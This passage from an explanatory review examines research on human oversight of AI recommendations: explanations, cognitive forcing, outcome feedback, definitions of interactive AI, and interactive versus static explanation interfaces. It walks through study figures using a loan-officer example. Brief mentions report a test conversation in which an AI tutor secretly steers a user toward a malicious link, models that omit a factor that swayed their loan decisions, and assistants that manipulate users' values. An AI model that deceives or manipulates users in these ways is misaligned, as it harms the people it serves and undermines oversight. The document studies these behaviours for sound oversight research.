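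People also read less when they had an explanation. About 83% of those without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. In this experiment, the explanations didn't lead people to accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Skipping documents could be riskier if the documents were longer or the explanation quoted them selectively.

Warren and colleagues' early trials suggest that the wording of the task also affects how much attention people pay to the AI. The researchers first asked testers whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. The testers concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. To draw more attention to the AI, the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. A bank that wants independent judgement might ask its officers whether the applicant will repay, rather than whether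 they accept the recommendation.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface design that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. The loan software might make the officer record her own decision first, or make her wait before she can read the explanation. On the cost-benefit account, cognitive forcing removes the effortless option, whereas a highlighted route reduces the effort the careful option takes.

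The founding study in AI research is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it found that forcing people to think made them accept fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, but also fewer of its right ones. Participants may therefore have become more reluctant to accept answers without getting much better at judging them. They also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings could easily reject the most effective one.

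Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no benefit from having people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer. Neither group saw any explanation of the AI's classifications.

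The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests. They then made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

Participants' accuracy after seeing the AI's advice fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten, all of which the AI got wrong. Judging the recordings before seeing the AI's answer didn't help overall. On the last ten, participants who judged first got 52% right, which is about chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because the AI was wrong each time, these figures are also catch rates. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and with only 24 people in each group, the apparent harm from judging first needs replicating. In the skin-disease experiments described earlier, doctors did worse on the AI's mistakes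 when they saw its suggestion first, so the evidence on timing is mixed.

The participants who judged first could still classify heart sounds. The accuracy of their first answers didn't change significantly over the experiment, but they then abandoned some of the correct ones. They also became less confident in their first answers, while their trust in the AI fell more slowly. When questioned afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked about it directly, 37.5% said they had noticed.

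Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. This was sensible given the information they had. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI really is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 224 of 1,000 recordings, and the AI will be right in about 192 of those. A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually defer to the AI.

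The first judgement reveals a disagreement, but the doctor still needs a way to settle it. These participants could replay the recording, but that was the evidence they had already used. The procedure didn't include telling them the right answers, so they couldn't easily discover that the 96% no longer applied. In the last ten recordings, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sound and its picture as an extra sign that something was wrong. This makes it harder to tell how much of the final drop was due to the bad advice.

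Human review lowered accuracy on the first ten recordings, when the AI worked well. Participants got 81% right, but would have got 90% by accepting all of the AI's answers. A hospital that judged them on that block alone would conclude that they should defer to the AI more, but doing so would have greatly reduced their accuracy by the last block.

### Giving up the single recommendation

Another idea is for the AI to stop recommending an answer. Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it evaluative AI. The system presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to weigh it. In the loan case, the officer might see steady earnings and a long tenancy as evidence for approval and two missed payments as evidence against it, with no score or suggested decision. Since there is no answer to accept, she has to form her own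 view.

Fok and Weld think that giving people arguments on every side could make them less likely to fix on the first answer they see. Their maze with three exits also shows why it might help people check. An argument for one option often isn't enough to make a choice, because the person needs to know how the others compare. But reading all the arguments takes more effort, so by the cost-benefit account some people will stop after the first.

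There is little direct evidence about evaluative AI, but a few experiments have tried partial versions of it. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five possible diagnoses did worse than those who saw one well-argued diagnosis. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks and showed people an AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

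The questions covered general knowledge, specialist science, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the human participants were paid online workers without specialist training. Across the main test set, the AI was right on 68.9% of questions, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between the AI's answer and the people's based on how confident each was raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

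The researchers then focused on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was lowest and human help should be most valuable. Some people saw the two suggested answers. Others used a version in which GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, passed those where its confidence was low to a person, and combined the results into a final answer.

| Share of answers that were right | No help | Two suggested answers | Question divided into parts |
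|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

Suggested answers helped significantly only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's answers made people rely on it too much. The table supports a milder conclusion, that the suggestions didn't make people good at catching errors. People did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had without help, and the uncertainty ranges for improvement overlap between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

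Xu and colleagues found no such imbalance when they divided up the questions, and they attribute this to people answering the parts without seeing the AI's answers. But by their own description, the interface displayed the AI's proposed answer to each part. Dividing the questions also didn't improve accuracy. And because GPT-5-mini answered most of the parts and wrote the final answer, it is hard to tell from the results how far people deferred to it. The study is therefore poor evidence that hiding an AI's answers prevents overreliance.

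The way the AI divided up the questions sometimes caused failures. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini turned the question of whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously into ten questions about gardening, including weeds, groundcover and how to keep cats away, so nobody got to consider the original question. The method got all 17 questions about deception wrong, although people working alone had got many of them right.

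It did better on questions that combine several facts, where people can look up each fact separately. On 20 such questions, the share that most participants got right rose from 45% to 55%. Looking at individual cases, the researchers noticed that suggested answers tended to help when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. People often did badly when checking was tedious and a wrong suggestion let them avoid it. They also tended to focus on the first suggestion and neglect the second, even when the second was right. The numbers are small and the researchers looked for these patterns afterwards, but the patterns match what happened in the mazes.

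People neglected the second suggestion, which is a warning for evaluative AI. Both partial versions still put the AI's top-ranked option first, so an interface without a ranking might do better, although its designer would still have to decide which option appears at the top of the screen.

### Finding out who was right

Unlike the doctors, the people solving mazes practised with the AI before the main task and learned after each maze whether their answer was right. This information, called outcome feedback, may matter a great deal when an explanation can't settle an answer on its own. Even if the bank never told the officer that the software misreads irregular earnings, she could work it out by seeing how enough cases turned out.

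Most experiments give people no chance to learn this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people working with AI do worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback in any condition.

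The table shows the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between people working with AI and whichever of the two did better alone. Negative numbers mean the combination did worse, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

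When people saw explanations but never learned the outcomes, the human-AI combination clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and outcome feedback, the combination tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. The estimated difference between these two conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. This pattern would be expected if explanations are useful mainly because people learn from them.

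None of the 74 studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so the pattern is only a correlation. Researchers who give feedback may also choose different tasks or AI systems. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. That strengthens the evidence, but the figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results in at most ten studies, and a few unusual studies could account for much of it.

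Marusich and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample, since explanations didn't help even with feedback. Feedback can only help if there is something to learn. If the explanations for wrong answers look just like those for right ones, seeing the outcomes won't help people tell them apart. Berger and colleagues found signs of this in the three studies for which they had data on individual decisions, where people learned to follow a better AI only when the task contained informative signals.

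Averages may also hide some of the benefit of feedback. Most studies report a person's accuracy over the whole session, including early decisions made before the person had much to learn from. A much better test would randomly give feedback to half of the participants and measure how many errors each group caught in the final third of the session.

Even if feedback works in the laboratory, the loan officer may not get it. Borrowers can take years to default, and by then she may not remember the file. She may eventually learn whether she was right to approve an applicant the software recommended refusing, but when she accepts a refusal, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The bank could find out by lending to a random few of the people it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on those who defaulted.

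## What makes an AI system interactive

Suppose the loan officer learns from feedback that the software misreads irregular earnings. She can override its refusal of one self-employed builder, but it will make the same mistake with the next one unless she changes something about the software. Researchers hope that interactive AI will let people do this, but they use the word "interactive" for anything from a button that reveals more detail to a tool for retraining a model. A claim that interaction improves oversight means little unless we know which kind of interaction it refers to.

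### Explicit, intentional and informed

Raees and colleagues set a strict standard in their 2024 literature review. They count an interaction with an AI system only if it meets three conditions:

- *Explicit*: it is obvious to the user that they are interacting with the system and that this will affect how it functions.
- *Intentional*: the user starts the interaction, stays in control of it and understands its effects.
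- *Informed*: the user is aware of the interaction and isn't just a passive source of data.

A system must meet all three conditions to count as interactive. An online shop that infers people's interests from their browsing meets none of them. A system that only explains its outputs meets only the third, because its users understand what it is doing but can't change it. The second and third conditions overlap, since both depend on what the user understands. In short, the user has to deliberately change what the system does.

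Raees and colleagues then sorted papers into five levels. The bank examples are added here.

| Level | What the paper covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Duplicate, unusable or off-topic | A second copy of a paper already found |
| 1 | Algorithms only | A new method for scoring applicants |
| 2 | People receive information or test the system | Officers compare two kinds of explanation |
| 3 | People supply data | Clerks label old loans so that engineers can train a model |
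| 4 | People actively influence the system | An officer corrects the model, and its later scores change |

They call level 3 "human-in-the-loop", though other researchers use that term whenever a person supplies data to an automated system or reviews, approves or corrects its work. They count only level 4 as interaction. The levels don't measure a paper's quality, and most of the experiments on explanations described so far, including the good ones, would be at level 2.

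### From 268 papers to 54

Raees and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Scopus for seven terms and collected 268 papers. They dropped 13 that weren't in English or that they couldn't obtain, and judged 39 of the rest to be at level 4. They found another 15 by following citations to and from those 39.

| Search term | Found | Kept | Added through citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 58 | 0 | 0 |
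| Interactive AI | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| Human-centered AI | 50 | 7 | 3 |
| Collaborative AI | 46 | 8 | 7 |
| Contestable AI | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Interactive machine learning | 23 | 13 | 3 |
| Hybrid intelligence | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 268 | 39 | 15 |

The label "interactive AI" is a poor guide, since only 6 of the 50 papers under it met the conditions. The share was much higher for interactive machine learning, in which people train or correct a model through repeated feedback.

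Of the 54 papers that qualified, 23 presented a working system, 10 a prototype and 21 a theoretical proposal. Fourteen were aimed at experts in a subject such as medicine and six at AI experts, while 29 were for users in general or didn't say who the users were. Raees and colleagues complain that researchers often test systems on AI experts instead of the people who would use them. They suggest that designers accept user input more readily where mistakes have minor consequences, which would explain why ten papers concerned education or training and only four healthcare.

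Only three of the 54 papers let users actively modify the algorithm. One presented a prototype by Nakao and colleagues in which people could change the weights on different attributes if they thought a model was unfair. Another 23 papers let users give feedback, and the remaining 28 allowed no modification.

Given these figures, the reviewers seem to have applied the three conditions loosely when screening papers. If an interaction has to affect how the system functions, it is hard to see how the 28 qualified. Users are also supposed to understand what they are doing, but only about 11% of the papers used transparent models. The reviewers' classifications agreed closely (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this only shows that they sorted papers consistently.

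### Four hard cases

A video site that learns from clicks is hard to classify, because whether a click is intentional and informed depends on the person as well as the design. Most people click to watch something, not to train the site. But a viewer who has worked out how the site learns might click on documentaries so that it will suggest more of them. She acts deliberately and knows the effect, even though the designers gave her no controls. A reviewer can't determine from a description of the system what users intend or know when they click.

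A chatbot that answers "why?" is harder to classify. The user starts the exchange, and the answer may come from a real analysis of a model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes one such tool, TalkToModel, which translates users' questions into operations that analyse the model. But asking questions doesn't change how the model works, so under the three conditions the chatbot's answer is still only an explanation.

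That changes if the user replies "ignore the postcode". With a language model, this instruction may affect every later answer in the conversation without changing the model's weights. Raees and colleagues don't say whether such a temporary change counts. It seems reasonable to count it if the instruction works, but users may not be able to tell whether it has. The models in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments rarely mentioned religion when it swayed a loan decision, so someone who told such a model to disregard religion couldn't confirm from its next answer that it had done so.

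An applicant who appeals a loan refusal is acting explicitly and deliberately, but usually on a single decision. The bank may approve the loan without changing the formula. Also, the software's user is the loan officer, not the applicant. Appeals might still help later applicants if the bank looks for patterns in them and fixes the causes.

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) lists clicking "approve" to accept a recommendation as one way people interact with AI, along with correcting data and changing how the algorithm works. By Raees and colleagues' standard, the officer's click doesn't count as interaction, because the software does the same thing afterwards. If the bank uses her clicks as training data without telling her, she is a data provider at level 3. If it does tell her, the click arguably meets all three conditions, but that doesn't make it good oversight. If she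 is in a hurry and approves everything, and the software is right 80% of the time, 20 of every 100 clicks will label a mistake as correct in the training data.

It helps to ask what each action changes:

| What the officer does | What changes | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for another explanation | What she sees | Nobody, unless she decides differently |
| Sets the missed payments to zero to see what happens | A trial score | Nobody, unless she decides differently |
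| Overrides a refusal | One decision | This applicant |
| Corrects an error in the file | One applicant's data | This applicant, now and later |
| Reports that the software misreads irregular earnings | Nothing, until an engineer acts | Possibly later applicants |
| Halves the weight on missed payments | The formula | Potentially every later applicant |

Only the last action clearly meets the strict definition. Reporting the problem could also qualify if the officer knows that engineers will act on it. But Raees and colleagues found that systems mostly store such feedback for AI experts to use in the next version.

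Overriding a refusal is the most direct way to stop an error, but it doesn't necessarily change how the software works. A system with a reliable override button can therefore support oversight without being interactive in the strict sense. Conversely, people can interact with a system by adjusting its formula without monitoring the results.

### What the zero means

None of the 58 papers on explainable AI qualified as interactive, because Raees and colleagues excluded papers that only offered explanations. This result is therefore not evidence that explanations fail. A paper could report that an explanation doubled the rate at which people caught errors and still not qualify.

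Some research does combine explanation with interaction, even though none of the 58 papers from the search for explainable AI qualified. The 54 papers include work by Kulesza and colleagues, and by Teso and Kersting, on systems that explain their answers and let people correct them, but this work didn't come from that search. The sample of 58 was also tiny compared with the 18,254 papers on explainable AI that Suh and colleagues later found. Even if it had been a random sample, finding none would be compatible with about 5% of the field qualifying, or some 900 papers.

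*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) used a looser definition and got a very different result. It classed an interface as interactive if users could adjust an explanation, explore it from different perspectives or ask for more detail. The review covered 146 papers and counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 non-interactive ones. Its search terms also favoured interactive designs, since a paper had to mention an interface or some form of the word "interact".

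The two counts are compatible, because Raees and colleagues looked for ways to act on the system, while Cappuccio and colleagues included ways to act on the explanation. Users of the tool described in *ReasonX* (2026), for example, can add or remove constraints and get a revised explanation. An applicant who was refused a loan could rule out any change to her income and ask what else would have got her the loan. The answer might be very useful to her, but the bank's formula would stay the same.

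We can't tell from either review whether interaction improves oversight. Raees and colleagues compared designs and didn't pool any results on accuracy or errors. The papers that Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed would be a weak basis for pooling such results, because they measured trust 33 times and task performance only 14 times.

### Simple patterns dominate

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), by a team at Johns Hopkins University, is closer to the loan officer's situation. The team reviewed 105 articles from 2013 to June 2023 on experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help. They broke the procedures down into 131 sequences of actions and looked for recurring patterns. One sequence can contain several patterns, so the pattern counts add up to more than 131.

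| Pattern | What happens | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The person sees the case and the AI's answer together | 67 |
| AI-follow | The person answers, then sees the AI's answer | 28 |
| Request-driven | The person asks for an answer or more information | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The AI provides related information but no direct answer | 16 |
| User adjustments | The person changes inputs or outputs, or gives feedback | 9 |
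| Delegation | The person or the AI hands over the decision | 9 |
| Guided dialogue | The AI asks for information, then suggests an answer | 6 |

In about half of the sequences, people saw the AI's answer along with the case. People requested the AI's answer in 14 sequences, but the request was compulsory in 11 of those, so this pattern is less interactive than it sounds. In five of the nine sequences where users made adjustments, the AI recalculated its output so that they could explore it. In the other four, their feedback was saved for improving the model later. None of the nine involved finance or business, so they provide no evidence about what happens when a loan officer can adjust the software.

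The Johns Hopkins team found far more healthcare research than Raees and colleagues did. Healthcare was the team's most common field, partly because it searched a medical database. But 14 of the healthcare sequences were AI-first and only three let people make adjustments, so researchers have studied doctors changing AI much less often than doctors using it.

Simple patterns may be less dominant in real workplaces than in experiments. Experimenters choose them because showing the AI's answer first is straightforward, and asking for the person's answer first makes it easier to measure the AI's influence. In 39 of the 105 articles, the AI was simulated, sometimes by a human operator, so participants may have had no model to change.

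### After language models

Both of these reviews stop in 2023, and newer ones describe more two-way interaction. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) covers work published up to August 2024 on people who write, draw, compose or design with AI. It distinguishes agency, which mainly means intentionally starting an action, from control, which is the means of carrying it out. For example, an officer who has to move a slider before she can close a file has some control but little agency.

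Of the 106 systems Zhang and colleagues classified, 52 acted only when users called on them or did something, 21 took some initiative, and 33 worked cooperatively with the user. These categories are not clearly defined. Zhang and colleagues define a "passive" system in one place as one that acts only when the user invokes it, and in another as one that subtly influences people. Their twelve types of control mechanism also include displays of the AI's confidence and its written reasoning, which Raees and colleagues would treat as explanations. Someone who edits a paragraph with an AI changes the paragraph but may leave the model unchanged.

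*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) studies how people actually use AI by classifying 250,000 conversations on a five-level scale, from the AI handling a task alone to a person being continuously involved. It defines the middle level as an equal partnership "outperforming either alone". This definition mixes up how much the person contributes with how well the pair performs, and a transcript can't show how well the person or the AI would have done alone.

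People can steer a language model in many ways by typing instructions, but the model may not support their agency in other respects. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested assistants on six behaviours related to human agency and found low-to-moderate support. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but the worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, so a single agency score can hide a serious weakness. Newer models may behave differently.

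Designers still have little guidance on which kinds of interaction to offer. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) surveys several recent reviews, one covering 291 papers, and argues that they list what systems offer but do not help designers match it to what users intend.

### Should users have more control?

Users often know things a system's designers don't, which is one reason to let them change it. Suppose 10 of every 100 files come from self-employed people whose earnings the software misreads, and an officer takes 12 minutes to check each one by hand, or two hours for every 100 files. If she could fix the rule instead, and testing the new one took eight hours, the fix would make up for that time after 400 files. It would also help applicants whose own officers hadn't noticed the problem.

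Raees and colleagues argue that users should be able to adapt AI systems and even help design how they work. They cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which giving pathologists more control over a tool for finding similar images affected how readily they accepted it. They also cite Nakao and colleagues' warning that excluding users could lead to monopolies over AI.

Making people more willing to accept an AI system may not help them oversee it. Raees and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can correct its output even slightly, but those people might also accept more of its errors. They also believe that a simple, restricted interaction is enough to make users feel they have agency. If so, a company could create that feeling with controls that do very little.

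Users also make mistakes, and those mistakes affect more decisions when users can change the system. An officer who wrongly overrides one refusal may cause one bad loan, but a bad change to the formula may cause many before anyone notices. Cai and colleagues raised a similar concern about medicine, where users' subjective interpretations could bias a model and lead to incorrect decisions. A bank could reduce this risk by testing changes on old files and having a second person approve them, but that takes more time.

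People may not want to spend that time. Zhang and colleagues describe research on news recommenders in which readers wanted agency but avoided intervening. This fits the cost-benefit account of why people skip checks. An officer with sixty files to clear has little reason to spend a day improving a rule if most of the benefit goes to her colleagues and the bank. The Johns Hopkins team also warns against adding interactivity for its own sake, citing earlier work in which more interactivity didn't necessarily make educational software better.

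Some systems save effort by involving people only when the AI's confidence is low. Raees and colleagues include such a system, by Mruthyunjaya and Jankowski, among their 54 papers. It fits their definition badly, because the AI determines when the user can intervene. This approach would also fail the builder if the software had high confidence that his income was low, because it would never refer his case to the officer.

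Even a willing and careful user needs to know what to change. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that people can't make informed corrections without adequate explanations. The Northside refusals, for example, came with a false explanation. An officer who believed that explanation might ask an engineer to reduce the penalty for missed payments, although the system had no such penalty.

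## Do interactive explanations work better than static ones?

The officer could have exposed the false Northside explanation by setting the missed payments to zero and seeing that the score didn't change. A static explanation doesn't allow this test. Changing inputs in this way is the most limited form of interaction, because she explores the explanation without changing the model. It doesn't meet the strict definition of interactive AI, but it is easier to build than a model that users can change, and users can't damage the model by mistake.

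### Selecting, changing and asking

Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reviewed 48 studies in which people used interactive explanations. They sorted the techniques into three kinds:

- *Selective*: the reader chooses what to see. A loan officer might click on "missed payments" to see the dates and hide everything else.
- *Mutable*: the reader changes something and sees what follows. Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, describe a tool by Cheng and colleagues that let people edit a university applicant's details and watch the predicted admission decision change.
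- *Dialogic*: the reader asks questions and gets answers. Chromik and Butz's example is a system that answers questions about charts, such as which age group has the fewest males, and adds that it found the answer by looking up the shortest blue bar.

Bertrand and colleagues found that interactive explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI, and that people considered them more useful. Interactive explanations also took longer to use. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted.

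The studies disagree about overconfidence, which matters more for oversight than joint performance does. Cheng and colleagues' interactive tool improved people's understanding of the admissions model but took longer to use. People might also understand a static explanation better if they spent longer on it, which complicates the comparison.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) report that designers still mostly offer static explanations. The most common interactive techniques let users ask for more detail or simulate a change.

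### Finding errors in worked solutions

The best evidence that an interactive format can help people catch errors comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked undergraduates to check worked solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. (It is 5 feet by 10, so 50.)

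Each student saw ten solutions in one of four randomly assigned formats. The plain format was ordinary text. The others presented the same reasoning as text divided into steps, as lines of simple code, or as a graph with quantities as nodes and calculations as links. Students decided whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. The researchers analyzed results from 125 students, excluding four who answered extremely quickly or slowly.

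| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Possible catch rate | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 71–82% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 78–90% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 81–92% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 84–95% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both accuracy measures, with no significant differences among the three. No two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues print the same overall test result for correct judgements, faulty steps and time, so at least two of the three must be wrong, but they also report separate comparisons between formats.

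Nine of the ten solutions each student marked were wrong. Someone who marked everything wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average student in every format. Zhou and colleagues call the first column an error detection rate, but it also includes the one correct solution.

The "possible catch rate" column, which is not in the paper, shows the range of wrong solutions students could have caught given their average scores. Students using the graph judged an average of 8.56 of the ten solutions correctly. They therefore caught between 7.56 of the nine wrong solutions (84%), if everyone recognised the right one, and 8.56 (95%), if nobody did. Even the lowest possible rate for the graph is higher than the highest possible rate for plain text, so the graph probably helped students catch more errors.

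The improvement in finding the faulty step is the study's most convincing result. Students might have caught more errors only because the graph made them more willing to call a solution wrong, but that wouldn't help them find the faulty step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so guessing would succeed at most a quarter of the time.

We know much less about how the formats affected students' judgements of correct solutions. Each student judged only one correct solution, giving about 31 judgements per format, and the researchers ran significance tests only for the nine types of error. This gap would matter if most solutions were correct. Suppose a language model gets 5 solutions in 100 wrong. Based on the table, the graph would help a student catch at most about one more of the five. If it also made her reject correct solutions 2 percentage points more often, she would wrongly reject about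 two more of the other 95. She might also catch fewer errors than these students did, because rare errors are harder to stay alert for.

Zhou and colleagues also used planted errors. The solutions came from an existing set with nine types of error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a number miscopied from the question. A language model's own mistakes may be harder to spot, particularly if a solution starts from a wrong interpretation of the question but is otherwise consistent.

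It is also unclear how much interaction contributed. Students could move back and forth through the steps, but they couldn't change a number or ask a question. The interactive formats also kept the question beside the solution, listed the question's key numbers in a summary, and gave each quantity its own colour, none of which requires interaction. A student looking for a miscopied number could quickly check the solution against the summary. The code format showed all the steps from the start, yet it did about as well as the others.

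Zhou and colleagues could have settled this by adding a fifth group that saw the graph, the summary and the colours on one page with no buttons. They recorded every click but don't report whether students who clicked more caught more errors.

### A slider against a chatbot

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives readers much more to do. It uses language models to translate a written mathematical proof into Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It then runs the Lean version on a number the reader chooses and shows the results beside each written step.

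One of their theorems is that *x*² − 1 is never prime when *x* is a whole number greater than 2, because it equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). A reader who moves the slider to 5 gets 24, which is 4 × 6. If she moves it to 2, she gets 3, which is prime, and the interface marks the steps that no longer hold. The factors are now 1 and 3, and multiplying by 1 doesn't make a number composite, so she can see why *x* must be greater than 2.

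Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of proofs with this system and another pair as ordinary text with Google's Gemini chatbot available for questions. They had 15 minutes for each pair and then answered questions from memory. Their answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the explorable proofs and 1.67 with text and the chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which tool they had used also preferred the descriptions they wrote after using the explorable proofs. But students did about equally well with both tools when putting scrambled proof steps in order.

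Both tools were interactive, so interaction alone can't explain the difference. Students asked Gemini 2.8 questions on average but looked at 10.8 examples with the explorable proofs. They wanted examples from Gemini too, since 18 of their 44 questions asked for the proof worked out on particular numbers. The slider showed them an example almost immediately, whereas with Gemini they had to write a prompt and read the reply. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that this speed may have led to the better results, and that running the formal proof made it possible.

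The students were trying to understand correct proofs, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a false one. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that if the system displays incorrect working, readers may believe it because it is supposedly backed by a formal proof. The proofs were also short, and the researchers had to adjust their instructions to the language models several times before some of the material was usable.

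### Conversations about a loan

Chatbots seem well suited to explaining AI decisions because people can ask about whatever confuses them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people. Each judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the recommendation. A second group could also use a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attribution, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the applicant's details. Two more groups got the same explanations through a chat in which they mostly picked questions from buttons and menus. For one of these two groups, the chat also compared the AI's reasons with those participants had given for their first answer, which is a partial version of evaluative AI. The last group could type any question to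 a chatbot based on GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and described the results.

| | Relative self-reliance | Agreed with AI | Accuracy | Catch rate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.57 | 74% | 62% | 30% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 86% | 65% | 15% | 34 |
| Chat with buttons | 0.23 | 89% | 67% | 13% | 52 |
| Chat using people's own reasons | 0.26 | 85% | 64% | 15% | 45 |
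| GPT-4 chat | 0.11 | 89% | 63% | 7% | 62 |

Relative self-reliance is how often people kept a right answer when the AI disagreed. It was significantly lower in every group with explanations than in the group without them, and significantly lower with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups.

He and colleagues don't report catch rates, but we can work them out because there were only two possible answers. Out of 100 recommendations, 70 were right and 30 wrong. If people accepted *R* right ones and *W* wrong ones, then without explanations:

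*R* + *W* = 74 (recommendations they agreed with)

*R* + (30 − *W*) = 62 (correct decisions)

This gives *R* = 53 and *W* = 21, so they overrode 9 of the 30 wrong recommendations, or 30%. With the GPT-4 chat, *R* = 61 and *W* = 28, so they overrode only 2 of the 30 wrong recommendations (7%) and 9 of the 70 right ones (13%). They were therefore more likely to override the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. These figures come from rounded averages and could be off by a point or two, but the drop from 30% to 7% is far too big for rounding to explain.

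The group with the most flexible conversation spent nearly three times as long on the study as the group without explanations and caught the fewest errors. Gaole He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which an explanation makes people think they understand something better than they do. This is plausible, since people who thought they understood the system better tended to rely on it too much, but the experiment can't show that the illusion caused the overreliance.

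According to the paper's abstract, chat gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, but chat had no significant advantage in the researchers' own tests. The GPT-4 group did worse on what the researchers call objective understanding. That measure compared the three factors people said had influenced their own decision with the factors that mattered most to the model. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score, so the measure is a poor test of understanding. The GPT-4 group was also a follow-up that wasn't in the preregistered plan, so its results need replication more than the others do.

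The results show that interactive explanations, whether a dashboard or a chatbot, can increase overreliance, and that an eloquent chatbot may increase it further. No group received a static explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that static explanations would have been safer.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct comparison. Its 42 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. The model made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw graphs of how each factor affected the prediction. Half could ask a chatbot about the graphs, and the other half could read a page of questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each, then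 made new predictions without help or feedback.

| | Chatbot | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Weak spots in the model identified | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was significant. Both groups predicted better than the model, whose average error was 120.6, but the explanations may not be the reason, because every participant also had feedback and common sense about cycling in the wind. Kruschel and colleagues wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, but this is too confident. Their test result implies that the chatbot could have reduced the average error by about 10 rentals or increased it by about 15. Either effect would be large compared with the 21 rentals by which participants beat the model.

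### Interaction or cheaper checking?

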